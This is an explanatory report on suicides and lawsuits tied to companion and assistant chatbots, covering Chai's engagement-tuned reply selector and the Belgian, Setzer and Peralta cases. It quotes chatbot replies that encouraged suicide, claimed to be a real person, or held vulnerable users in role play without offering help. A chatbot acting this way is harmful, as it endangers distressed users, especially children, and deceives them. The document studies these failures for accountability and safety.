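# Deaths and Lawsuits Linked to Chatbots: Which Features of the Deployment Setting Recur

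## What a deployment setting is, and how these cases are known

A death is linked to a chatbot when relatives, police or journalists have pointed to the person's conversations with an AI chatbot as a cause or a contributing factor. Most of these deaths were suicides. The chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Some of the people who died used companion apps, which companies sell for friendship, romance or role-play with a character. Others used general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which people also use for homework and recipes. Families who have sued object to what the chatbots wrote and to how the companies set the products up: who could use them, how long a conversation could run, and what happened when someone mentioned suicide. The companies have contested these claims in court.

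The first publicly reported case came in March 2023, when a Belgian widow described her husband's death after six weeks of conversation with a character on the app Chai. By early December 2026, press reports and court filings had identified roughly twenty users who died, a count that excludes any death nobody connected to a chatbot. The number of lawsuits has grown faster. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 US product liability suits against AI companies in early November 2025. A year later, the coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in San Francisco alone included 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lawsuit totals are a poor measure of how many users died, because some plaintiffs are alive and allege psychological harm, and 30 suits filed in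 September 2026 concern one mass shooting in Canada, according to the law firm Edelson (2026). State governments have also sued, mainly over OpenAI's safety claims. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California sued in November, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

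### One message through the layers

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) divide a chatbot into a model, a product and a set of policies, and match a kind of intervention to each. A developer can change the model's training data, redesign how the product refers people to suicide resources, or rewrite the policy on when to escalate a case. The deployment setting consists of the product and policy layers, which include everything around the trained model that shapes a conversation.

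Suppose a fifteen-year-old types "I don't see the point any more" late at night, after seventy-nine other messages that evening. The company made its first relevant choice before the conversation began, when it decided whether to require an account and whether to check users' ages. OpenAI (2025) described a system it was building to predict whether a user is under 18 and send minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. If such a system misclassifies the fifteen-year-old, or the company has no such system, the product treats the fifteen-year-old as an adult.

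A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the company's software assembles a new block of text for the model each time the user sends a message. The text begins with instructions, usually hidden from the user, that set the persona (the chatbot's name, character and manner). The company or, on many companion apps, another user may have written these instructions. The person chatting can often change the persona too, by asking. The software may then add cross-conversation memory, which is stored notes from earlier chats. The company chooses what to store, for how long, and whether memory is on by default. The conversation so far comes last, up to the limit of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account when writing a reply. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or compress something, so it may lose an alarming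 remark from three hours earlier but keep the persona instructions.

Memory designed to make a chatbot feel personal is different from memory designed to detect danger. In August 2025, ChatGPT already had the first kind, but OpenAI was still researching how to make it respond properly when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and apart from general memory. OpenAI's reasoning is that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after a week of distress. In the company's internal tests on simulated high-risk cases, its updates improved safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate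 ones. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate can't be calculated from these figures.

Next the software passes the assembled text to a model, which the company also chooses. OpenAI, for example, has rerouted some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The model then writes a reply according to its training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and steer people toward help, including the 988 crisis line in the United States.

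Programs called classifiers may also check the exchange, sorting text into categories such as "self-harm" or "harmless". The company sets the threshold at which they act. Lowering it catches more people at risk but produces more false alarms. OpenAI conceded that its system failed to block some replies, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

Crisis handling, in the narrow sense, is what the product does after a conversation is flagged. It can show a hotline, end the chat, alert a person, or do nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes another option for teenagers, in which the company may notify a parent if automated detection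 and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. For the fifteen-year-old in the example, this works only if a parent has already linked the two accounts. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off in a crisis by ending the chat may itself be harmful.

Finally, the reply appears in an interface, which may include a portrait, a voice or a reminder to take a break. Here too, the company can tune the product so that people talk longer or come back more often, which is called engagement optimisation. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states suing OpenAI allege that it used flattery and imitated emotion to do this. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention and does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

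### The setting, the model and the person

A model-level failure is a bad reply that comes from the trained model itself and would appear in other products built on it. In principle, this is easy to test by running the same model with a different persona, no memory and a short session limit, and seeing whether the reply changes. But nobody can rerun a real conversation that way after a death. Some safeguards are also hard to classify as part of the model or part of the product. For example, OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT to refer users to a hotline, though the referral looks like a product feature.

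Safeguard decay, the weakening of safe behaviour as a conversation grows longer, is even harder to classify as part of the model or the deployment setting. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The weakness is in the model, but whether a user encounters it depends on how long the company lets a session run.

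Most safety testing would miss an interaction like this because, as Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe for Whom?*, evaluators mostly test isolated prompts and replies, without the interface or the pattern of use. Some tests do cover finished products. In one transcript from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated bereaved user disclosed a suicide plan to a deployed companion chatbot with a "Friend" persona. The chatbot praised her preparations and offered no crisis resource in 20 turns. The product clearly failed, but the transcript can't show how much the persona contributed without the same conversation run on the bare model.

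The person's own circumstances are separate from both. Kempermann and colleagues collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety, first with no information about the user and then with a profile. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the rating of the same replies from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. The size of the drop is doubtful because the researchers did not formally validate the automated judge against human raters, and the study did not test crisis conversations. However, ratings fell for all three models and for both health and financial advice.

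Saltz and Leibowicz name past attempts and self-harm as the most reliable predictors of suicide, and also list risk factors such as trauma, recent stressful events and social isolation. Most AI systems have no access to that history. Even clinicians who have it predict suicide badly. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. So neither a history of suicidal thoughts nor a terrible chat log shows whether someone would have died without the chatbot.

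### Isolation, and the other features to compare

"Isolation" comes up constantly in these cases, and people use it for three different things.

A person may have been alone before they opened the app. The product did not cause that, but the company can decide how the product responds to a lonely user. A person may also withdraw from friends and family during months of use. The product can influence this by being available at every hour and encouraging attachment, but worsening depression can cause both the withdrawal and the heavy use. Finally, the chatbot may discourage someone from confiding in others, for example by advising them to keep suicidal thoughts from a parent. The product's influence is most direct in this case because the discouragement is in its replies, which anyone with the chat log can check.

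Isolation is one of six features that make the cases comparable.

| Feature | What to establish in each case | Where the best evidence lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Who set the name, character and manner; whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or a partner | Chat logs, product settings |
| Memory | What carried over from earlier chats, and whether warning signs did | Stored memory notes, company documents |
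| Session length and frequency | Hours at a stretch, and how often over how many weeks | Message timestamps |
| Isolation | Alone beforehand, withdrawing during use, or discouraged from telling others | Medical records and relatives for the first two, chat logs for discouragement |
| Access by minors and visibility to others | The user's age, any age check, and whether anyone else could see the chats or receive an alert | Account records |
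| Crisis handling | Hotline, end of chat, alert to a person, or nothing | Chat logs, the company's records of flags |

### The legal terms

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, the document in which plaintiffs set out their allegations. In a wrongful death claim, relatives or the estate allege that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the death. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict product liability makes a seller liable for harm from a defective product even if the seller was careful. One such defect is a design defect, a flaw in the design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs often try to prove it by describing a safer design that was feasible. Failure to warn means that the company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about. Plaintiffs must prove causation in all of these claims, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for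 Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful death claims.

Strict liability applies to products, but OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In the main ruling so far, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's suit proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but not for claims that arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, read the decision as part of a wider shift by courts toward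 examining defaults, warnings and safeguards instead of individual messages.

That distinction is close to the one between the deployment setting and the replies. It gives lawyers a reason to write complaints about age checks and missing safeguards, regardless of how much those contributed to a particular death. A missing age check is also easier to frame as a design defect than a bad reply is, because, as National Law Review notes, no specific piece of programming produces a specific reply.

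### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Findings of fact by a court after a trial would be the strongest evidence, but there are none. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026. At the stage the Florida case reached, a judge takes the allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Settlements are even weaker evidence. When Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits in January 2026, Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

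The best available evidence is the chat log. It shows what the person wrote, what the chatbot replied, and when. A complete log can also settle whether the chatbot offered a hotline. But most published logs are excerpts chosen by one side, and they leave out the rest of the person's life. Police and medical findings are the next best evidence. They can establish how and when someone died and any earlier illness, but they seldom cover what the chatbot contributed.

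Company statements deserve more trust when they go against the company's interest. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is strong evidence that this happens, though not that it happened in a given case. Its assurances that later safeguards work are weaker evidence. Journalism is less reliable than company statements on average, but it varies a lot. A reporter who has read the full log and interviewed the family can offer better evidence than any press statement, while many articles only repeat a legal complaint.

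Allegations in a complaint rank last as evidence. They may well be true, and they often quote real logs, but lawyers write them to win the case. Much of the research relies on the same few cases. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful chatbot behaviour, uses a design code developed with attorneys involved in some of the lawsuits. The paper acknowledges that the cases are too few to establish the risk statistically, but argues for caution on the ground that companies commonly recall other consumer products after only a few linked deaths.

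The complaints are also not independent of each other. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight state suits of October 2026 share counsel and large identical passages. One advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, had helped file a dozen private suits against OpenAI before adding four more that week. If several complaints describe the same feature, it may have recurred in several people's lives, or one legal team may have looked for it each time.

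## The Belgian man and Chai's "Eliza": a companion tuned for engagement

There is no legal complaint in the earliest case, and almost everything public about it comes from one newspaper interview with the widow, excerpts from the chat logs, and what the company wrote and told reporters about its product. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (2023) broke the story on March 28. The widow did not want her name published, so the newspaper called her Claire and her husband Pierre.

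Pierre was in his thirties, had two young children and worked as a health researcher. Claire said all was well until about two years before the interview. He had begun a doctorate, lost enthusiasm after disappointing results, and put the thesis aside. He then read everything he could find about climate change until it became an obsession. By her account, he cut himself off from his family, grew very religious, and came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent disaster. She had urged him to go to a hospital emergency department a year before the final crisis, well before he found the chatbot. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

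Six weeks before his death, Pierre began talking to Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. He told his wife, who at first paid little attention. He typed more and more, on his phone and laptop, and she later compared Eliza to a drug he took morning and evening. She learned what the conversations contained only after he died, when the family found them saved on his devices.

### What the logs show and what rests on the widow's word

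La Libre, which had access to the conversations, reported that they began as a rational discussion of overpopulation and the limits of economic growth, and that Eliza went along with Pierre's reasoning almost every time. In the excerpts the newspaper printed, Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, and Eliza replied that they were dead. It also wrote that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together "as one person, in paradise".

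La Libre printed the last exchange word for word. Eliza asked Pierre why he had not done it sooner if he wanted to die, and then whether he still wanted to join it. He said yes and asked for a hug, and Eliza agreed. Eliza did not direct him to help during the exchange. It also asked about what seems to have been an earlier attempt, and Pierre answered as though there had been one. He added that he had been suicidal once before, after a Bible verse that he took as a sign from Eliza. If these remarks describe real events, he was in serious danger some time before the last conversation. But Eliza may have made up the earlier attempt and Pierre may have played along, and the newspaper does not explain the passage.

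The best-known detail of the case, that Pierre proposed to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI, has weaker support because it comes from Claire's description of the logs. La Libre printed no exchange in which he made this offer or Eliza accepted it. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reported only that the chatbot "seemed to" encourage him in the idea. The published text does show the chatbot treating his death as a way for them to be together.

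Claire is also the only source for how much Pierre withdrew and how heavily he used the app. She is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza. The psychiatrist he saw from time to time agrees, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. That opinion deserves some weight because it comes from a clinician who knew him, but no report gives the psychiatrist's reasons, and Pierre had been ill enough to worry his wife a year before he opened the app.

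### How Chai built the product

The app ran on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that anyone could download and modify. La Libre wrongly reported that Eliza used ChatGPT technology, but GPT-J is a much smaller model. Chai Research, a company with a handful of employees in Palo Alto, fine-tuned GPT-J, meaning that it trained the model further on text it chose.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's methods and appeared in the same month as the news reports. The researchers used a version of GPT-J tuned on novels and other literature. They had found that ordinary dialogue data made the replies "bland and uninteresting". A model trained on fiction tends to continue a conversation the way a novel would, which may explain why Eliza wrote about paradise and eternal union. Nobody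 has tested this explanation on Pierre's conversations.

Users talked to the model through a persona, which Chai called a character. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) describes characters on the app such as "possessive girlfriend" and "your goth friend". Users could also make their own by writing an opening message, a prompt and a list of facts for the character to remember. The app's default character was named Eliza, but searching for that name also brought up several user-made Elizas with different personalities. The reports do not establish which one Pierre talked to, so either Chai or a stranger could have written its instructions.

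### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

The last layer decided which reply the user saw. Chai's paper gives an unusually plain account of engagement optimisation, with the company's own numbers.

Paying people to judge replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers used the behaviour of Chai's users instead. They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and recorded what the user did next. In one labelling scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent enough further messages, and as a failure otherwise. In another, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. They also tried using the star ratings that the app occasionally asked for, but this lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

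With these labels they trained a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that reads the recent conversation and a possible reply and estimates how engaging the reply is. If *r* is a reply and *y* = 1 means that it was engaging, the score is

R(*r*) = P(*y* = 1 | *r*, conversation so far).

Each time a user sent a message, GPT-J drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This selection step didn't change GPT-J itself, so it belongs to the deployment setting.

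Chai then ran A/B tests that gave some users the selector and others the same chatbot without it. The most informative test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration requests | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
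| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All of these changes are relative to the chatbot without a selector. Irvine and colleagues give no starting rate for retention, so the reported increase could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13% or from 30% to 39%. The margin of error on the 30.3% increase is 4.5 points, so the effect is clear. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so longer conversations and returning users are partly separate goals. The paper's abstract reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the highest figure in its tables is 51%, from a reward model trained on 12 million replies.

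Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, but it also required more computing power, so the researchers stayed with four.

We can learn little from these averages about people who used the app as Pierre did. Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of at most 100 messages, because a few very long ones would make the average unstable. On October 25, 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer. But 1.2% of them, more than 6,000, had over 500, and about 500 conversations had over 5,000. Pierre wrote to Eliza morning and evening for six weeks, so he probably had one of these very long conversations, which the length measure excludes.

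Chai tested its chatbot on a very large scale for whether users stayed, but the tests had no measure of harm. In the training data, a reply that persuaded a suicidal user to close the app and phone someone would have counted as a failure because the conversation ended there, while one that agreed with the user and drew another message would have counted as a success. The reward model also received only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, roughly 200 words, so a mention of suicide from a few exchanges earlier could easily fall outside that window. Mieke De Ketelaere, the Belgian AI expert who put the family in touch with La Libre, made the broader criticism in the title of her interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*.

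The selector may have made Eliza so agreeable. The incentive to keep users engaged favours agreeable replies, and La Libre's description of the logs is consistent with this explanation. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the selector favoured agreement, and language models often agree too readily without one. It is also unclear whether the replies Pierre received went through the selector. Some users in each test had no selector, and Claire did not say exactly when her husband died, so nobody can match his six weeks with Eliza to a version of the product.

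### The warning Chai added, and two tests

Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to hold EleutherAI responsible, though Chai had started from its model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. This is good evidence that Chai did the emotional tuning, but Rialan did not say that the tuning caused the death. His co-founder, William Beauchamp, described the product as "this model that they can love" and said that some users had asked to marry the AI. Beauchamp called it a tragedy when people "experience something bad" and said Chai was working to minimise harm.

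Before Chai made any change, De Standaard's reporters tested the app. They created a character called Shirley and posed as a depressed person. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up, but soon suggested suicide and told them to go ahead if they wanted to die. The app never showed a warning or offered a helpline. When the newspaper sent Rialan a screenshot, Rialan replied that the bots "are meant to be friends", that the company had never intended harm, and that its team was very small.

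A few days later Rialan sent back a screenshot of a new feature that had started on a Monday, apparently the day before La Libre published its story. When a user mentioned suicide, the app now showed a message directing them to an aid organisation. Beauchamp told Vice that staff had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death, and compared it to the notices on Twitter and Instagram. In an example Beauchamp supplied, a user asked a character called Emiko what it thought of suicide, and a hotline appeared with the reply.

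Vice then tested the updated app by explicitly asking for help with suicide, and the chatbot still provided harmful information, including methods. This is not very surprising, since the fix consisted of text beneath the conversation, which does nothing to stop the model from writing a dangerous reply. The test shows that the app could still fail on the most obvious kind of request days after the company announced a fix. One journalist's test can't show how often the app failed in this way, and Vice's direct request was unlike Pierre's conversations.

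The warning may not have lasted, either. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), reported in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that from July to September 2025, Chai and two other companion apps, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to support when they wrote about self-harm. By then Chai had either dropped the 2023 feature or failed to make it work for these users.

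### The six features in this case

In the table below, "documented" means that log excerpts, product tests or the company's statements support the point, and "alleged" means that it rests on Claire's account.

| Feature | Judgement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Documented | Eliza wrote as a jealous romantic partner; who set this up is unknown |
| Memory | Unknown | No report says what the app kept from earlier chats |
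| Session length and frequency | Alleged | Morning and evening use for six weeks; no published timestamps |
| Isolation before use | Alleged | He had withdrawn into his reading |
| Isolation during use | Alleged | Nothing but Eliza mattered to him any more |
| Discouraged from telling others | Unknown | No such advice in the published excerpts |
| Access by minors | Absent | He was an adult |
| Visibility to others | Alleged to be lacking | His wife knew of Eliza but read the chats only after his death |
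| Crisis handling | Documented | No helpline until Chai added one after the death |

Session length is the feature that Chai's records could most easily establish. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, which would have allowed Pierre at most 2,940 in six weeks. But the limit was a way to sell subscriptions, which removed the cap. De Standaard's reporters found that the app constantly pushed them to subscribe for 14 euros a month. Nobody has reported whether Pierre paid.

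Some of these gaps may never be filled, because the family has stayed anonymous, the full logs are not public, and no known lawsuit would force Chai to produce account records. Belgian authorities opened an investigation of the company in July 2024, after a complaint from the lawyer Pierre Dewitte. Dewitte, then a researcher at KU Leuven, had told the newspaper Le Soir in 2023 that the conversation history contained concrete exchanges about suicide, which Vice also reported. If so, the unpublished part of the log may be worse than the part La Libre printed.

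The evidence on isolation is also less clear-cut than the usual summary of the case suggests. Pierre had pulled away from his family before he first wrote to Eliza, so the app did not start his withdrawal. But when he was already alone with his fears, Eliza told him that his wife and children were dead and that he loved the chatbot more than his wife. Both remarks put the chatbot in the place of the people most likely to notice that he was in danger, though neither was an instruction to keep a secret.

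## Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta: role-play characters and children

Character.AI is a companion app like Chai, where people talk to characters written mostly by other users. Two children who used it died less than four months apart. Juliana Peralta, 13, of Thornton, Colorado, died in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, 14, of Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024. Sewell's case became public first because his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Juliana's parents learned only in 2025 that she had discussed suicide with a chatbot, and they sued that September.

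Most of the public evidence about Sewell comes from his mother's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), which quotes his chats, his journal and a police report. Juliana's case offers a better check on the family's account because reporters from The Washington Post (*A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot*, 2025) and CBS News (*A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*, 2025) read about 300 pages of her conversations with one character. Character.AI declined CBS News's interview request and said in a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

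### Sewell Setzer

According to Garcia, Sewell began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. He wrote under names such as Daenero and Aegon. He also used characters that posed as therapists. Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual role play with him even though he had mentioned his age in his chats.

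By May or June he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom, and he quit the junior varsity basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes. The school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up in the morning, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began using his snack money to pay for the app's $9.99 monthly subscription.

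His parents saw the decline and tried to stop it. They took his phone at night or as a punishment, and he hunted for old devices. Once he borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and opened a new Character.AI account on it. They also found a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended that he spend less time on social media. The therapist did not know about Character.AI. According to Garcia, she and Sewell's father understood at most that such products were a kind of game in which children made up characters.

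On February 23, 2024, after Sewell talked back to a teacher, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany and would do anything to be with her again. On February 28, he found the phone and logged in. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted the last messages in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Sewell promised to come home to Dany, and the character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and it replied, "Please do my sweet king". He died shortly afterwards.

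The timing supports Garcia's view that the app harmed her son, since he changed within weeks of starting to use it and her complaint describes no earlier trouble. But worsening depression could also explain both his withdrawal and his heavy use. Garcia also alleges that Sewell took his life because he had lost access to Character.AI. A New York family similarly told the court that their 14-year-old daughter attempted suicide after her mother cut off the app. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but both are consistent with strong dependence on the product, and in limiting access both parents were doing what most people would advise.

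Garcia alleges that Sewell was too young to understand that Dany was not real. Roose (2024) reported in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, published in The New York Times, that he did know. Sewell's journal is compatible with either account. He wrote that he and the character both "get really depressed and go crazy" when apart, and he listed "not being lonely" among the things he was grateful for. Garcia's claim that the company deceived him depends on whether he knew, but he could have become attached to Dany either way, because people can love a character they know to be fictional.

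His chat logs are also less reliable as evidence because Character.AI let users edit a chatbot's replies. The word "edited" appears under some messages in the chats Garcia recovered, and she could not see their original wording. She states that the screenshots in her complaint are unedited unless that word appears.

### Juliana Peralta

Juliana was an honour-roll student who loved art. She downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 and, according to her parents' lawsuit, was already feeling isolated when she began confiding in Hero, a chatbot based on a character from the video game *Omori*. At first she wrote about difficult classes and friends who left her out, and Hero told her that it would never leave her out.

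Juliana's parents, Cynthia Montoya and Wil Peralta, monitored what she did online. The family's devices charged in the hallway overnight, and Montoya sometimes checked the apps on Juliana's phone. When she saw her daughter typing, she assumed she was texting friends. Her parents told CBS News that Juliana had mild anxiety and had become more distant in her last few months. Neither news report describes a decline at school like Sewell's. Montoya booked an appointment with a therapist, but Juliana died about a week before it. Police found Character.AI open on her phone. When the family received the police report six months later, Montoya did not recognise the app's name and associated it with Disney characters and anime.

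By CBS News's count, Juliana told Hero 55 times in less than three months that she felt suicidal, an average of more than four times a week. When she wrote that there was no hope and that she was about to write a suicide letter, Hero told her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." The Washington Post found that Hero's tone stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker. Montoya says her daughter "didn't need a pep talk" and instead needed immediate hospital treatment.

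The logs contradict part of the lawsuit. Juliana's parents allege that the app cut her off from family and friends, and that its replies led her to believe it was "better than human friends". But The Washington Post found that Hero had suggested she tell people in her life how she felt and had advised her to go to the therapist. The logs are compatible with the parents' narrower claim that Hero also kept encouraging her to come back to the app. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) quotes a message in which Hero offered "to lend an ear whenever you need it".

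Montoya told CBS News that 10 to 20 other characters had sexually explicit conversations with Juliana and that Juliana never started one. The 300 pages that reporters read were conversations with Hero, so these claims rest on Montoya's own reading of the records.

Both children repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in their journals. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents both families, presents this as a sign that Juliana, like Sewell, believed she could enter the reality the app had created. But "shifting", the idea of moving one's consciousness into a desired reality, also circulates in online forums unrelated to Character.AI, and either child could have first found it there. According to the lawsuit, Juliana discussed shifting with Hero, so the chatbot may have reinforced the idea.

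### How Character.AI builds a character

Users create a persona on Character.AI by filling in a form, which Garcia's complaint describes partly from the company's own instructions. The creator enters a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, and a greeting that opens every conversation. The longest field, the "definition", can hold any text, but creators mostly use it for example dialogue, in which each line has a speaker's name, a colon and a message.

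Example dialogue works well because a language model continues the pattern it is given. If the sample lines show a queen who speaks tenderly and never mentions being software, the model will most likely produce another line like them. A creator can also explicitly instruct the model to stay in role. Garcia's complaint quotes no such instruction, but example dialogue alone can have much the same effect.

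Character.AI users can also play a part by writing a persona for themselves, which influences how characters address them. When Sewell, a ninth-grader in Florida, wrote as Daenero, the model was continuing a scene between two fictional people.

Creators can make a character public, but they never see other people's conversations with it. The creator writes the greeting, and the model generates everything else the character says. A stranger who wrote a character for fun therefore had no way of knowing that a child was telling it about suicide.

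Character.AI itself added features that made characters seem more human. Three dots appeared while a reply was loading, as they do when a person is typing. Characters stuttered or wrote "Uhm". In November 2023 the company gave subscribers voices for the characters, and Garcia alleges that Sewell used them after the company emailed him about them in January 2024. She infers this from the emails and has no record of him using a voice.

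The app displayed the line "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in small type, but the characters could contradict it. In August 2024, someone testing the app for Garcia opened an account as a 13-year-old and asked a character called Mental Health Helper if it was a real doctor. It answered that it was a real person and not a bot.

Garcia's side also tested how well a definition controls a character. They told one character never to kiss anyone, and it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. They told another never to curse, and it listed swear words on request, though less readily in a fresh chat. Garcia uses these results to argue that the company, not the creator, controls what characters do. The tests were few, and the people who ran them wanted the app to fail, but the results suggest that a persona sets a tone better than it enforces a limit, and that some of the bad behaviour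 came from the underlying model.

### Why staying in role gets in the way of crisis handling

To handle a crisis, a chatbot has to treat a message as coming from a real person, stop the role play, and direct that person to someone who can help. Role play requires the chatbot to treat the same message as part of the story and answer in character.

In one conversation that Garcia quotes, the Daenerys character asked Sewell whether he had a plan for suicide. He replied that he was considering something but had doubts about it. "That's not a reason not to go through with it", the character answered. This reads as encouragement, though the confusing double negative may have been a clumsy attempt to disagree. A boy in that state should not have had to work out which was meant. A counsellor might also ask about a plan, but would use the answer to decide how urgently to get help. The character had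 no means of getting help, so the role-play simply continued. Garcia alleges that the character also kept bringing up suicide after Sewell had first mentioned it.

Not every exchange pushed Sewell toward death. In another, he told Dany that he would keep living "just for you" and asked the character not to hurt itself either. It promised, apparently after asking him not to hurt himself. Then it asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. The character may have given him a reason to stay alive, but that reason was the character itself, and he lost access to it five days before he died.

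His last messages show how fiction can conceal danger. Within the story, "come home" meant a reunion with Dany. The words don't mention suicide, so only someone who knew about the earlier conversations would have been alarmed. Eliza had offered the Belgian man a similar reunion in paradise. In June 2024, a tester posing as a 13-year-old on Character.AI said she didn't want to be here any more, and a character invited her to "come to my reality".

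Hero failed more gently. It objected when Juliana talked about suicide, but it stayed in character as her friend and promised to get through it with her. Christine Yu Moutier, the chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that in some publicised cases chatbots seemed to put the specialness of the relationship above "the person staying alive".

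A product can deal with this by having something outside the character interrupt. Character.AI had no such feature for conversations about suicide when either child died. A company spokesperson confirmed to The Washington Post that it first added a pop-up with a crisis line around October 2024, about two years after launch. The company announced the pop-up the day after Garcia sued. Chai had added its own warning in March 2023, less than three weeks before Sewell opened his account, so both the danger and a basic remedy were already public. Interrupting a scene was also feasible, since the app displayed eight notices during the August 2024 tests that a character's sexual reply had broken its guidelines.

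The pop-up responds to phrases about self-harm and suicide, so it would probably have appeared during many of Juliana's 55 disclosures and during Sewell's conversation about a plan, but not during his final exchange.

### What Garcia claimed, and what Judge Conway held

Garcia's lawyers focused the case on the app's design. The complaint lists changes that she says would have made the app safer, including removing first-person pronouns, "um", typing dots and lifelike voices, making warnings clearer, and blocking sexual material for users under 18. The list, which Garcia presents only as examples, doesn't include how the app should respond when someone mentions suicide, but elsewhere she faults the company for failing to offer Sewell help or tell his parents.

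Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because its characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* quotes the defence as saying that this protection covered even "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide". The company compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which courts have protected. It also argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that it had owed Sewell no duty of care. Garcia also sued Google because it had supplied computing services to Character.AI and later licensed the company's technology. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app.

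In Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia answers that the issue was the companies' design of the chatbot, not the words themselves. She argues that they knew, or should have known, that the chatbot they designed would produce those words.

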